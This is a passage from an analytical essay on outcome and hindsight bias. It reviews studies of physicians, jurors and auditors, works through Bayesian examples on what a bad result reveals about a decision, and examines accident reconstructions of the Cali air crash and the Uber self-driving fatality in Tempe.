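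The supervisors made more criticisms after bad results (2.35 per case against 1.80), but about 97% of their written comments concerned the reasoning rather than what happened to the patient. Someone reading such a review later would find a list of faults in the resident's thinking, each of them possibly fair, and no sign that the list would have been shorter if the outcome had been good. Writing the comments did not lead the supervisors to change their scores. Van Sassen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Zwaan and others, in which physicians found twice as many errors in an ambiguous case when the diagnosis had turned out to be wrong.

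### How harm turns into blame

Accounting researcher Kathryn Kadous's dissertation, *Juror decision-making in professional liability cases* (1996), separates two ways a company's collapse can make its auditor look negligent to jurors. Hindsight bias is one, and jurors may also raise the standard of care, demanding more work than they otherwise would. In her experiments, news of the loss raised both jurors' estimates of its probability and the amount of work they thought an auditor should do. These two shifts accounted for the effect of the news on their ratings of the auditor. She later added an emotional explanation, in which people feel bad about the harm and take that feeling as a sign that someone is to blame.

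The Dutch physicians' estimates fit the foreseeability account. In the abdominal pain case, they put the chance of a bad result at 14.9% when they didn't know the outcome and at 32.4% when they knew the bad result had happened. If the risk had been one in three, sending the patient home would have been harder to defend. But the experiment can't show that the higher estimates caused the harsher verdicts, since the physicians might equally have disapproved first and then chosen an estimate to match.

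Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, examined the steps between a result and blame. In the first of their ten experiments, 169 Americans read about a strawberry farmer who spent money on her workers' kitchens instead of on flood protection. In one version the river stayed low, and in the other a freak downpour flooded the lodgings and killed a worker and his two children. Readers of the second version thought that the farmer had had less reason to expect a dry year. Those who thought so also tended to call her negligent, and those who called her negligent blamed her more. After controlling for these answers, Kneer and Skoczeń found that the flood had no significant effect on blame (p = 0.16). The participants answered all the questions in one sitting and in the same order, so some of these links may come from people keeping their answers consistent.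 The later experiments provide better evidence. In them, the effect of the result shrank most when an expert stated what the probability had really been.

The same chain explained only about a third of the effect on how much punishment people thought the farmer deserved, so foreseeability can't fully account for it, at least for judgments about penalties.

Reviewers can also misjudge the standard of care, because it is vague. In Kadous (2000), *The effects of audit quality and consequence severity on juror evaluations*, people acting as jurors set a higher standard for auditors when the losses were severe. They rated careful auditors better than careless ones after moderate losses, but just as badly after severe losses. The Dutch physicians, by contrast, could still tell good care from poor care after bad results, since 44% accepted the care in the abdominal pain case and only 5% accepted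 it in the chest pain case.

Good work can raise the standard used to judge it. Maksymov and Nelson (2017), in *Malleable Standards of Care Required by Jurors When Assessing Auditor Negligence*, varied how thoroughly an auditor had tested a company's books. More thorough testing directly made a negligence verdict less likely, but it also led jurors to expect more testing, which made the verdict more likely. The pattern held when jurors stated the standard only after reaching their verdict, and Maksymov and Nelson conclude that jurors partly use the standard to justify what they have decided. None of these cases included an algorithm's recommendation, which might make the standard more stable or add a reason for blame.

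In *Improving Jurors' Evaluations of Auditors in Negligence Cases* (2001), Kadous tested whether a bad result affects blame through jurors' emotions. She gave some jurors an instruction meant to discredit their bad feelings as a clue to the auditor's blame. Jurors who didn't get the instruction rated the same audit more harshly after a bad result. Among those who did, the effect of the result disappeared and ratings depended more on how good the audit had been. This suggests that emotion played a part, because an instruction about feelings should do little if jurors were simply misjudging probabilities. But this is a single experiment, and the journal printed a critical discussion of the article (2001) that raised concerns about its theory, design and analysis.

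Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, showed 212 people three hospital incidents with the findings of an investigation, and varied whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died. On a five-point scale, ratings of the staff's responsibility rose from 2.99 after little or no harm to 3.25 after a death, while ratings of how avoidable the incident had been stayed at about 4. People apparently held staff more responsible for a death without thinking that it had been easier to prevent. This is some evidence that an outcome can affect judgments of responsibility without making the harm seem more foreseeable, but the shift was small, and the avoidability ratings were already so high that they had little room to rise.

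### Judgments that barely moved

Not every study finds that the result changes the verdict. Some of Graber's co-researchers had earlier asked Iowa physicians whether patients in malpractice vignettes should have been referred to a specialist. Changing the patient's outcome barely affected their answers, while changing the symptoms affected them considerably. Graber and colleagues summarize that work as showing that the outcome influenced ratings of care much less than the physician's management did. Psychiatrists reviewing the release of suicidal or violent patients also rated the risk higher when they knew of a death, but were not significantly more likely to call the care negligent.

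The wording of the question may explain part of the conflict. Physicians can judge whether a patient needed a specialist by asking what they would have done themselves, and they often have settled habits about that. The outcome has more room to influence them when they grade someone else's care as adequate or poor. A small study of group discussions also suggests this. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, gave British doctors a case based on a real homicide investigation and let them discuss the risks. Halfway through, the researchers told them that the patient had killed himself, killed someone else, or done neither.

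The doctors kept to the management plans they had preferred, but their account of the case changed once they learned the outcome. Those who heard of a homicide put more stress than before on passages about danger to others. Those who heard of a suicide said they had been oversensitive to that danger. When nothing bad had happened, the doctors thought much better of the original plan. These results are preliminary and come from only ten participants, who had committed to a plan in front of colleagues before they learned the outcome and may not have wanted to abandon it.

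Reviewers can also reach a severe verdict without being told the result. Graber and colleagues used a real claim about a 35-year-old woman who went into hospital with severe abdominal pain and died of a perforated ulcer. Their summary stopped a few hours before her death. Of 18 community physicians who read it, 16 rated the care below standard, as did all 16 academic physicians. Every community physician would have ordered an abdominal scan or a surgeon's opinion on admission, when the treating physician ordered neither.

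The review was not fully blinded. The physicians surveyed knew that the case was real and that the survey was testing a way to improve the malpractice system. They also read that by the second evening the staff had to rub the woman's breastbone to rouse her, so they could probably guess the outcome. The physicians who wrote the summary had chosen the facts and decisions most likely to have affected her outcome, which is hard to do without the outcome in mind. Still, the consensus on what should have happened at admission rests only on her history, examination and tests, so it is hard to attribute to hindsight.

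### Reviewers who disagree

A verdict also depends on who gives it. In the four real cases from the earlier Iowa work, between 37% and 62% of physicians considered the care reasonable, so the patient's lawyer and the physician's lawyer could each have found an expert who sincerely agreed with their side. Graber and colleagues also report that 64% of the community physicians with unorthodox views about practice thought their views were mainstream.

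Anesthesiologists have studied how much case reviewers disagree. *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988) found that 42 anesthesiologists reviewing 48 mishaps agreed more often than chance would predict (p < 0.0001) on whether the care had been appropriate. The p-value doesn't show how often two reviewers would reach the same verdict. According to Cooper, pairs of reviewers who independently read the same claims files showed fair to good agreement overall, but only slight agreement when the injury was temporary. Cheney concluded that experts agree too little about the standard of care for courts to rely on individual witnesses as heavily as American courts do. John Lunn said that the British inquiry into deaths after surgery had stopped looking for the "causes" of anesthetic deaths because judgments varied too much.

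The pairs of reviewers agreed fairly well on cases of permanent injury. Cooper notes that this may only reflect the tendency to condemn care after such an injury. Two reviewers who know how badly the patient fared can lean the same way and agree even if neither has judged the care correctly. A hospital that checks its reviewers against one another would count that agreement as reliability.

Adding reviewers reduces disagreement more than it reduces bias. In the Dutch abdominal pain case, a physician picked at random has a 16% chance of giving an unfavorable verdict without knowing the result, and a 56% chance when told the result was bad. If three physicians vote independently and the majority decides, the chance of an unfavorable verdict falls to about 7% when they don't know the result, but rises to about 59% when they know it was bad. A majority vote makes the verdict more likely to match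 what most reviewers think, even when they think it because they know the result.

### From vignettes to real claims

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short written cases, which let the researcher hold the care fixed and change only the ending. No real claim allows that, but the written cases leave out most of what surrounds a real review, including fees, opposing experts, consequences for the physician and hundreds of pages of records. Plaum and colleagues suspect that their short cases understate the bias, because a full record gives a reviewer more places to find confirmation, such as an odd heart tracing that meant little at the time. A long record might also reduce the bias by documenting the physician's reasons more fully, and studies of short cases can't show which effect is stronger.

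A further difficulty is that only one of the 191 Dutch physicians had experience with a medical disciplinary committee, and about a fifth of the country's emergency physicians took part. Experience might help, since Lea and colleagues report that people with expertise in patient safety showed weaker outcome effects than others. But the share of these experts who recommended a punitive measure rose from 15% after little or no harm to 24% after a death, about the same increase as among the general public (25% to 34%). With 41 experts, that rise amounts to four people.

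In a real malpractice claim, the patient has nearly always come to harm, so the useful comparison is between physicians who knew of a bad result and those who knew no result. In the Dutch cases, knowing of a bad result lowered "adequate" ratings by 40 percentage points for abdominal pain, 22 for trauma and 3 for chest pain. Physicians also rated care more favorably after good results, which matters to hospitals when they choose which cases to review. Of the physicians who knew no result, 92% found the chest pain care inadequate, but a hospital that reviews only bad results would never examine that care if the patient had gone home well.

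## When a bad result is good evidence of a bad decision

The Dutch physicians who learned that a patient's appendix had perforated judged the decision to send the patient home much more harshly than physicians who were not told the outcome. Some of that harshness may have been justified, because the bad result gave them some reason to suspect that the examination was less careful than the written case suggests. We can't tell how much of an outcome effect is bias without knowing how much the result should have changed the reviewer's judgment.

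Baron and Hershey found outcome bias in all five of their experiments, but they also noted that a result can be legitimate evidence of what the decision maker knew. A reviewer who doesn't know what odds a physician faced may reasonably suppose that they were worse if the patient died. They also thought it reasonable to presume that a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident came from bad decisions when the reviewer knows only the result. A result is most useful as evidence when the decision maker knew much more than the reviewer does, especially if he has a motive to mislead the reviewer about what he knew.

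In an experiment by Mitchell and Kalb, nurses judged a colleague who had, for instance, left a bed rail down. Learning that the patient had fallen out of bed changed the nurses' estimates of how probable a fall had been. That may be hindsight bias, but the fall may also have suggested that the patient was drowsy or restless, which the colleague could have seen on the ward.

People can also learn the odds for later decisions from results, as they could from the cards from the unknown deck in Baron and Hershey's last experiment. This works only over a series of similar decisions.

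Baron and Hershey also thought it could make sense to punish worse harm more severely, partly because the severity is a clue to negligence and partly because such a rule might set a clearer precedent. The argument from precedent applies even when the reviewer knows exactly what the person knew, but it supports only a harsher penalty, not a lower rating of the decision itself.

### Calculating how much a result should count

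Suppose 10% of the decisions in a hospital department are careless, and harm follows 20% of the careless decisions and 5% of the careful ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, 100 are careless and 20 of those end in harm, while 900 are careful and 45 of those end in harm. A reviewer who knows only that a case is one of the 65 harmful ones should put the chance of carelessness at 20 in 65, or 31%. That is about three times the 10% rate for all decisions, but the decision was still probably careful.

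Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. If *C* stands for a careless decision and *H* for harm, then

P(*C* | *H*) = P(*H* | *C*) × P(*C*) / [P(*H* | *C*) × P(*C*) + P(*H* | not *C*) × P(not *C*)]

= (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.02 / 0.065 ≈ 0.31.

The chance that a harmful decision was careless is the share of all decisions that were both careless and harmful, divided by the share that were harmful.

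The rule is easier to use with odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if the decision was careless than if it was careful, here 0.20 / 0.05 = 4. The reviewer multiplies his starting odds by this ratio. If he starts with a 10% belief that the decision was careless, his odds go from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, or 31%. If he was already 60% sure from reading the file, his odds go from 3 to 2 to 6 to 1, or 86%. Reviewers who start with different beliefs should therefore reach different conclusions from the same harm.

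Good results should count for much less than bad ones here. When no harm follows, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.95, and the chance of carelessness falls only from 10% to 8.6%. Most careless decisions end well, so a good result is poor evidence of care. Yet the American emergency physicians raised their ratings more after good results than they lowered them after bad ones. A rise that large would make sense only if they had expected a bad result.

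If the file already shows everything that bears on care, and the harm was a matter of chance, harm is equally probable after careful and careless decisions. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the reviewer should not change his mind. Baron and Hershey's roulette gambles were such cases, though nobody in them had any money at stake. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, ran an experiment with real money. One student could spend money to raise a second student's chance of winning a prize, and a random draw then determined whether the second student won. The second student saw exactly how much the first had spent and could pay to punish him.

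Students punished bad luck as heavily as a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. When they had to set the punishment before learning the result, their punishments were twice as responsive to effort. Outsiders with no stake in the prize were just as biased. Another group of outsiders saw one round and guessed the same person's average effort across all rounds. They guessed lower after bad luck, although luck had no bearing on effort.

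Brownback and Kuhn suggest that people respond as if they were in a more familiar situation, where they can't see how hard someone tried and the result is a useful signal. On that account, outcome bias comes from a sensible habit that people follow even when the reason for it doesn't apply.

### People compared with their own Bayesian answer

When the likelihood ratio is above 1, a bad result should change people's judgment of the decision, but they may change it too much or too little. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, examined this using judgments of auditors accused of negligence. They calculated how probable negligence should have seemed to each person after the bad result, given that person's own prior beliefs, and compared this Bayesian probability with the person's actual judgment. People overreacted when the Bayesian probability was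 relatively low, which is outcome bias, and underreacted when it was relatively high, which is reverse outcome bias.

Peecher and Piercey had predicted the pattern from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. Most people prefer a sure $200 to an 80% chance of $300. Yet most also prefer a 20% chance of $300 to a 25% chance of $200, although the ratio between the probabilities is the same in both pairs. A drop from certainty to 80% seems to matter more to them than a drop from 25% to 20%.

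The theory captures this with a probability weighting function, a curve showing how heavily each probability counts in people's choices. People give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a 10% chance of winning counts like 19%, and a 90% chance like 71%.

If a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 2% chance that one of the department's decisions was careless, harm should raise his estimate to about 8%, but on that curve 8% would feel like 16%. If he starts at 60%, harm should raise his estimate to 86%, but that would feel like 66%, which is hardly a change. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the curve to gambles for money, so these figures only illustrate the shape of the prediction.

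Peecher and Piercey found the pattern in both detailed and abstract cases, and in both foresight and hindsight. Anderson (2011) reports in *The Effects Of Hindsight Bias On Auditors' Confidence In Going-Concern Judgments* that when negligence was most probable, people's judgments were objectively better in hindsight than in foresight.

Grenier, Peecher and Piercey (2007), in *Judging Auditor Negligence*, put the point where overreaction gives way to underreaction at a Bayesian probability of 40%, and found that most earlier remedies for outcome bias worsen the underreaction above that point. This matters because American civil courts usually decide by the preponderance of the evidence, under which negligence must be more likely than not, so the legal threshold falls where people underreact. On the curve for gambles, a correct probability between 50% and about 65% would feel like less than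 50%, and an auditor who had probably been negligent would win the case. Exaggerating small probabilities would change no verdicts, because it never raises them past 50%.

That reasoning would make juries too lenient, if anything. But Brown, Majors and Peecher (2020), in *Evidence on how different interventions affect juror assessment of auditor legal culpability*, describe earlier research as showing that jurors are too harsh on audit firms under realistic conditions, when fraud comes to light after a clean audit opinion. Both findings can be true because Peecher and Piercey took people's prior beliefs as given. They tested whether judgments followed from those beliefs, not whether the beliefs were reasonable. Jurors who greatly overestimate how often auditors are careless could react too little to a bankruptcy and still be too harsh.

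Lipe (2008) responded in the same issue, in *Discussion of Judging Audit Quality in Light of Adverse Outcomes*. In any case, probability weighting is only one possible explanation for the pattern. People who are unsure of the right answer and stay too close to the middle of the scale will also give answers that are too high when the right answer is low and too low when it is high.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, developed a related idea in which the strength of the evidence matters, not the final probability. People often know which way news should shift their beliefs but not how far, so they shift them by a moderate amount, which is too much for weak evidence and too little for strong evidence. In one experiment, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds,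 and estimated how likely it was to have come from each deck. When the decks were nearly alike, people treated the card as about twice as informative as it was. They began to underreact at a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, for example when spades made up 60% of one deck and 40% of the other. Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern among basketball fans predicting games, in betting markets and in stock option prices.

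The two accounts disagree about the department's harmful cases. A likelihood ratio of 4 is strong evidence, so Augenblick and colleagues' result implies that people would underreact whether they started at 10% or 60%. Peecher and Piercey's result implies that people who started at 10%, and should end at 31%, would overreact. The predictions reverse for a reviewer who already strongly suspects carelessness and then learns a result that means little. Augenblick and colleagues would expect him to overreact, while Peecher and Piercey would expect him to underreact.

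A model in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* implies that people who neglect one feature of a problem overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, but that this pattern may not hold when they neglect several. Real reviews may therefore not fit the pattern neatly, since a reviewer could easily neglect both how rare carelessness is and how much he has already learned from the file.

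### Studies that count every outcome effect as bias

Many studies show only that a result changed people's ratings, but conclude that the result biased them. Peecher and Piercey objected that people generally *should* judge auditors more harshly after a bad result. In 1992, Hershey and Baron had similarly argued that other research on judging decisions by their outcomes failed to establish a bias.

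Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that this criticism rests on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the mistake of reasoning that careless decisions lead to harm, harm occurred, and so the decision was careless. Harm doesn't prove carelessness, but by Bayes' rule it does make carelessness more probable whenever the likelihood ratio is above 1. Carelessness may still be improbable, as in the worked example, where the reviewer ends at only 31%. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias. That is true, but a hospital deciding whether to hide results from its reviewers does need to settle it.

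Kadous concluded from her dissertation experiments that outcome effects "represent bias" in audit litigation. Her jurors set a higher standard of care after a loss, which supports her conclusion because one company's collapse is little reason to change one's view of what all auditors ought to do. They also gave higher estimates of the probability of a loss, but this is weaker evidence of bias, since people who know little about auditing may reasonably learn something about the risks from a loss.

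Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, proposed a strict test, under which researchers may call people's decisions biased only if they gave participants the information a perfectly rational person would need to find the right answer. They found that only 10 of 39 studies of assisted decisions that had reported flaws in people's judgment passed. Among the experiments on outcome bias, Baron and Hershey's gambles and Brownback and Kuhn's game pass because participants had all the relevant facts. The medical cases generally don't, because nobody told the physicians how often harm follows adequate and inadequate care.

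The medical results are still useful, because we can reverse the calculation to find how strong the evidence would have had to be to justify the change. For the Dutch cases, the table treats the share of physicians who called the care inadequate as one reviewer's degree of belief that it was, which is a rough assumption.

| Case | Care called inadequate, no result known | Care called inadequate, bad result known | Likelihood ratio that would justify the change |
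|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 16% | 56% | 6.7 |
| Trauma | 69% | 91% | 4.5 |
| Chest pain | 92% | 95% | 1.7 |

In the abdominal pain case, the change is right only if a perforated appendix is nearly seven times as probable after inadequate care as after adequate care. But both groups of physicians read the same account of that care, so the ratio has to come entirely from what the account left out. Omissions in a case written for an experiment seem unlikely to account for so large a ratio, so at least part of the effect is probably bias. The required ratio falls as the initial suspicion rises, which resembles Peecher and Piercey's pattern. But nobody knows the true ratios, and the chest pain figure depends on about two physicians.

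Mertins, Salbador and Long (2013), reviewing the accounting research in *The outcome effect*, suggested that researchers look for ways to help evaluators draw on the relevant information in a result without misusing it. This is harder than minimizing the outcome effect.

### Thin files and full logs

The less a file shows about how someone made a decision, the more a reviewer can learn from the result. Suppose the only record of a harmful decision is the date and the choice. A reviewer who ignores the harm will put the chance that the decision was careless at 10%, although the right figure is 31%. If he does this for all 65 harmful cases, he will expect six or seven careless decisions among them when there are 20.

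A reviewer who counts the harm as evidence has to avoid counting it twice. The starting belief in Bayes' rule should be what he would have believed without knowing the result, but most reviewers know the result before they open the file. Suppose a reviewer who didn't know the result would have put the probability of a bad decision at 30%, and hindsight has raised this to 60%. If he then also treats the harm as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4, he reaches 86%, when the correct figure is 63%. Peecher and Piercey found that people react too little at the high end, but that doesn't prevent this error, because the starting belief is already too high.

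Decisions that involve an algorithm often leave better records. A clinic's system can store the image, the software's version and score, and the time the radiologist signed the all-clear. In Baron and Hershey's terms, a log makes facts that only the decision maker had part of the information she shares with the reviewer.

Suppose that a log would expose 80 of the 100 careless decisions in the worked example, by showing a signature within seconds of opening the image, for instance, and that no careful decision looks like that. If the log of a harmful case shows nothing of the kind, the decision was either one of the remaining 20 careless ones or one of the 900 careful ones. If those 20 are as likely to end in harm as the other 80, 4 of them do, along with 45 of the careful ones, so the chance that the decision was careless is 4 in 49, or 8%. Without the log, that chance would be 31%.

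The log of an automated decision can be nearly complete. If the clinic has kept the inputs and the exact version of the software, an engineer can rerun it and see how it reached its output. The woman's later cancer gives no further information about that process. It may still be evidence that the software performs poorly on images like hers, but one case is very little evidence without the results of many other decisions.

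Grading the software by such results also has limits. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a paper on assessing language models' decisions, treats outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. Software that receives only the image lacks the information to learn the true odds for a woman whose main warning sign is in her family history.

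Assisted decisions leave a larger gap in the record, because the log covers the software's work but little of the radiologist's. It shows that the score was low and that she agreed with it, but not whether she noticed a faint shadow and judged it harmless or never saw it, or whether she formed her own opinion before looking at the score. A radiologist who studied the image for a minute and one who left it open for a minute while answering a message can leave identical records.

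The missed cancer is some evidence about whether the radiologist studied the images or just accepted the software's score. Suppose that the software wrongly clears 10 women with cancer in every 1,000, and that a radiologist who studies the images carefully catches 4 of them, while one who accepts the score catches none. A missed cancer is then 10 / 6, or about 1.7, times as probable when the radiologist accepts the score. If radiologists do that 10% of the time, a reviewer who learns of a missed cancer should raise the probability that this radiologist did so to about 16%. If careful study would have caught none of the 10, a missed cancer is equally probable either way, and the reviewer's estimate should stay at 10%.

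So the result is only weak evidence of a bad decision, and a ratio of 1.7 is close to the range where Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to evidence. The reviewer would learn more from knowing why the radiologist agreed. He can ask her, but she also knows about the cancer now, and that may have changed her memory of that morning.

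## Accident investigation: reconstructing what could be known at the time

The senior colleague at the clinic can look up the software's score and question the radiologist. Accident investigators often can't question anyone because the crew is dead, but they tend to have richer records, such as flight data, cockpit conversation and video. They use these to try to rebuild the situation as it looked to the pilot or driver before the crash, because nobody can judge whether a choice was reasonable without knowing what the person faced. This is difficult because investigators start from the wreckage and work backwards.

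### Working backwards from a crash

In December 1995 an American Airlines flight from Miami hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia. The official investigators attributed the crew's errors partly to haste. The flight had left almost two hours late, and the captain had asked the first officer to keep the speed up in the descent. Ten minutes later the controller offered them a different runway, and the pilots accepted within four seconds, with the first officer remarking that "we'll have to scramble to get down". In *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (2002), the ergonomics researcher Sidney Dekker objects that the investigators picked these fragments out of more than half an hour of flying, although each remark was made in different circumstances. He argues that once they had settled on haste as the theme, they searched the recording for more of it and produced a neater story than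 what the pilots experienced.

Dekker overstates this a little, since the remark about scrambling is clearly about haste. But we can't tell from the recording whether haste set this flight apart. Crews of late flights that land safely may make similar remarks, which are evidence about the cause only if crews who crash make them more often.

Working backwards from a crash also makes continuous activity look like a series of choices between right and wrong actions. The Cali crew could have refused the runway change, and at each later point they could have done something else that would have saved them. Dekker argues that the pilots mostly saw no choice, because they were carrying on with what they were doing and had no strong reason to stop. After a crash at Charlotte in 1994, American investigators wrote that the airplane could have come through the windshear if the crew had held the nose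 at 15 degrees, set the thrust to a particular value and raised the landing gear on schedule. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the crew did otherwise.

Hindsight also makes missed warnings look obvious. Boeing listed the signs that the airplane near Cali was turning left towards the mountains, including a curved line on the map display, a displaced course needle and a bank of about 16 degrees. All of this was available to the pilots, but Dekker asks how much of it was observable, meaning that two people busy with a new approach would have looked at it and understood it. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook describe how reviewers wrongly assume that people who showed some piece of knowledge in training will recall it whenever it matters, that anyone who sees a reading on a display will understand what it means, and that the goal that turned out to be critical should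 have been the obvious priority. When the crew's behavior still looks baffling, reviewers tend to conclude that the crew didn't try hard enough.

Comparing people's actions with written procedures has a similar weakness. One of the Cali pilots made a computer entry without checking it or getting the other's approval, contrary to procedure. Dekker points out that practice nearly always departs from procedure somewhere, including on flights that land safely.

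Dekker's alternative is to work forward through the events. The investigator describes what happened in order, in the words pilots would use, and plots beside it what the instruments showed at each moment. He then works out from the crew's tasks and goals what they were probably attending to, and only after that applies psychological terms. If he jumps straight to "loss of situation awareness", others cannot check how he reached that conclusion. Dekker concedes that even a careful reconstruction remains tentative.

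Both works rely on the principle of local rationality, that what people do makes sense to them given their knowledge, goals and limited attention. The principle is useful to investigators because it prompts them to look for reasons. But they can't use it to decide whether the conduct was acceptable, since it applies to careless people, such as drivers who text, as much as to careful ones.

The case against backward investigation rests mainly on close reading of accident reports and on laboratory studies such as Fischhoff's. Woods and Cook note that little data exists on how people in an industry react to its failures. It is well established that knowing a result distorts judgment, and plausible that it distorts investigators' judgment in the ways Dekker describes, but nobody knows by how much.

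### Prevention as a defense of hindsight

Investigators have a good answer to part of this criticism. They are investigating because a crash happened, and their task is to prevent the next one. If a barrier would have stopped the crash, it may be worth building, whether or not anyone could have foreseen the need for it. Dekker accepts that asking what could have gone differently is useful for preventing accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that the agency does not assign fault and that the law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

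But prevention also requires foresight. A regulator with a limited budget has to estimate how likely each danger is in future, and hindsight bias inflates the estimate for a danger that has just caused an accident. Findings about causes also easily become findings about people. The NTSB has to state a "probable cause", and its statement for the collision covered in this 2019 report begins with the failure of the woman in the driver's seat.

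### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software on a test route in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The software made the driving decisions, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the software's log and the cameras.

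| Seconds before impact | What the software did | The SUV and the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had detected nothing | The operator looked down towards the center console |
| 5.6 | Radar picked up an object; classified it as a vehicle, not in the SUV's path | The woman was about 350 feet ahead, with nothing blocking the view |
| 5.2 | Reclassified it as an unknown object, standing still | |
| 3.9 | Treated it as a vehicle travelling along the next lane | The SUV came out of a curve, 243 feet from the point of impact |
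| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Reclassified it as a bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Saw an unknown object partly in the SUV's lane; planned to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Placed a bicycle in the SUV's path; began a one-second hold on braking | |
| About 1 | | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | Ended the hold, sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown | |
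| 0.02 | | The operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly failed to register that something was crossing the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second hold to stop the car from braking violently at false alarms. The operator got no warning when the hold began. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard to reduce the impact.

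The NTSB's statement that the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact is easy to misread. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and at 5.6 seconds it had only a radar return that it took for a vehicle outside its path. Dekker's distinction between available and observable data is useful for machines too, but here the log shows exactly how the software interpreted the data at each moment. Investigators had no such record of the operator's thinking. She told them that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet, which showed the route and let her log unusual events. The tablet's log showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes, and her phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the drive.

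To find out whether an attentive driver would have avoided the crash, the NTSB had to decide when such a driver would have noticed the woman. It chose 3.9 seconds before impact, when the road straightened and she had just entered the lane beside the SUV's. It didn't choose 5.6 seconds because drivers on a curve don't usually scan beyond their own lane. It calculated that a driver who noticed her at 3.9 seconds and braked fully within 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time.

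This calculation looks too strict. The 1.9 seconds is close to 3.9 seconds minus the 2.1 seconds the SUV needed to stop. But a car braking to a halt covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time. From 44 mph, at the braking force the police measured, the SUV needed about 70 feet to stop. A driver 243 feet away could have waited about 2.7 seconds before braking. The conclusion that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash, or at least made it less severe, is therefore better supported than the NTSB's figures suggest.

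Whether the operator could have stopped in time still depends heavily on the moment from which her reaction is timed. If she takes 1.5 seconds to begin braking and the timing starts 3.9 seconds before impact, she stops about 75 feet short of the woman. If it starts at 2 seconds, when the woman first becomes visible on the dashboard camera's recording, the SUV hits her at about 32 mph. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much further there than the recording suggested, so judging by the recording alone would be too lenient on the operator. The police also ran a test in which an officer in dark clothing stood by the road with a bicycle, and a colleague driving at 5 mph saw her from 637 feet. The colleague was presumably expecting a pedestrian, much as a reviewer of an old mammogram expects a tumour.

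### What was knowable in Tempe before the crash

The finding against the operator does not depend on the crash, because a supervisor who had watched a recording of the same drive without a pedestrian would have had the same grounds for discipline. Her job was to watch the road, and Uber forbade phone use at the wheel. During the 31.5 minutes in which the SUV was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The crash drew attention to her conduct. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, and investigators found no sign that anyone at the company had ever reviewed her recordings.

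Much of the case against Uber also relies on facts from before the crash. Its operators routinely encountered jaywalkers, and it used motorized dummies to train them for this, but its software could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. The company knew that operators used their phones because it had caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018, although it rarely checked the cameras. It had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager.

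A fair reconstruction also has to include the evidence that may well have made the test program look safe to someone in the company. Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, none of the fleet's 37 recorded crashes and incidents had involved hitting a pedestrian, and the city's records for that stretch of road showed no injured pedestrian in ten years. But that record was weaker evidence than it seems. If each run carried a 1 in 17,000 risk of killing someone, there would still be about a 5% chance of completing 50,000 runs without a death.

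Other findings depend more on the outcome. The NTSB holds that Uber took away a layer of safety when it removed the second person from its test vehicles in the autumn of 2017. That was foreseeable in general terms. But the second person's main task had been to make notes on a laptop, so we can only guess whether a colleague in the passenger seat would have seen the woman in time or got the operator to put the phone away.

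Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, in 20 versions that varied how fast and at what angle the woman walked. The SUV missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking pace, and the SUV was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian system worked. Volvo also had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, restaged the crash on a closed course and found that the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. These tests are good evidence about what would have prevented this death, but little evidence about whether switching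 the system off was unreasonable, which depends on how serious the interference was and what Uber put in its place. The NTSB's stronger point is that the replacement was weaker, since Uber's software braked less hard and did not brake at all if it could only soften a collision.

Uber ran a simulation of the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognized the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But Uber's engineers had changed the software after the crash, knowing what it had failed to do, so it was almost certain to pass.

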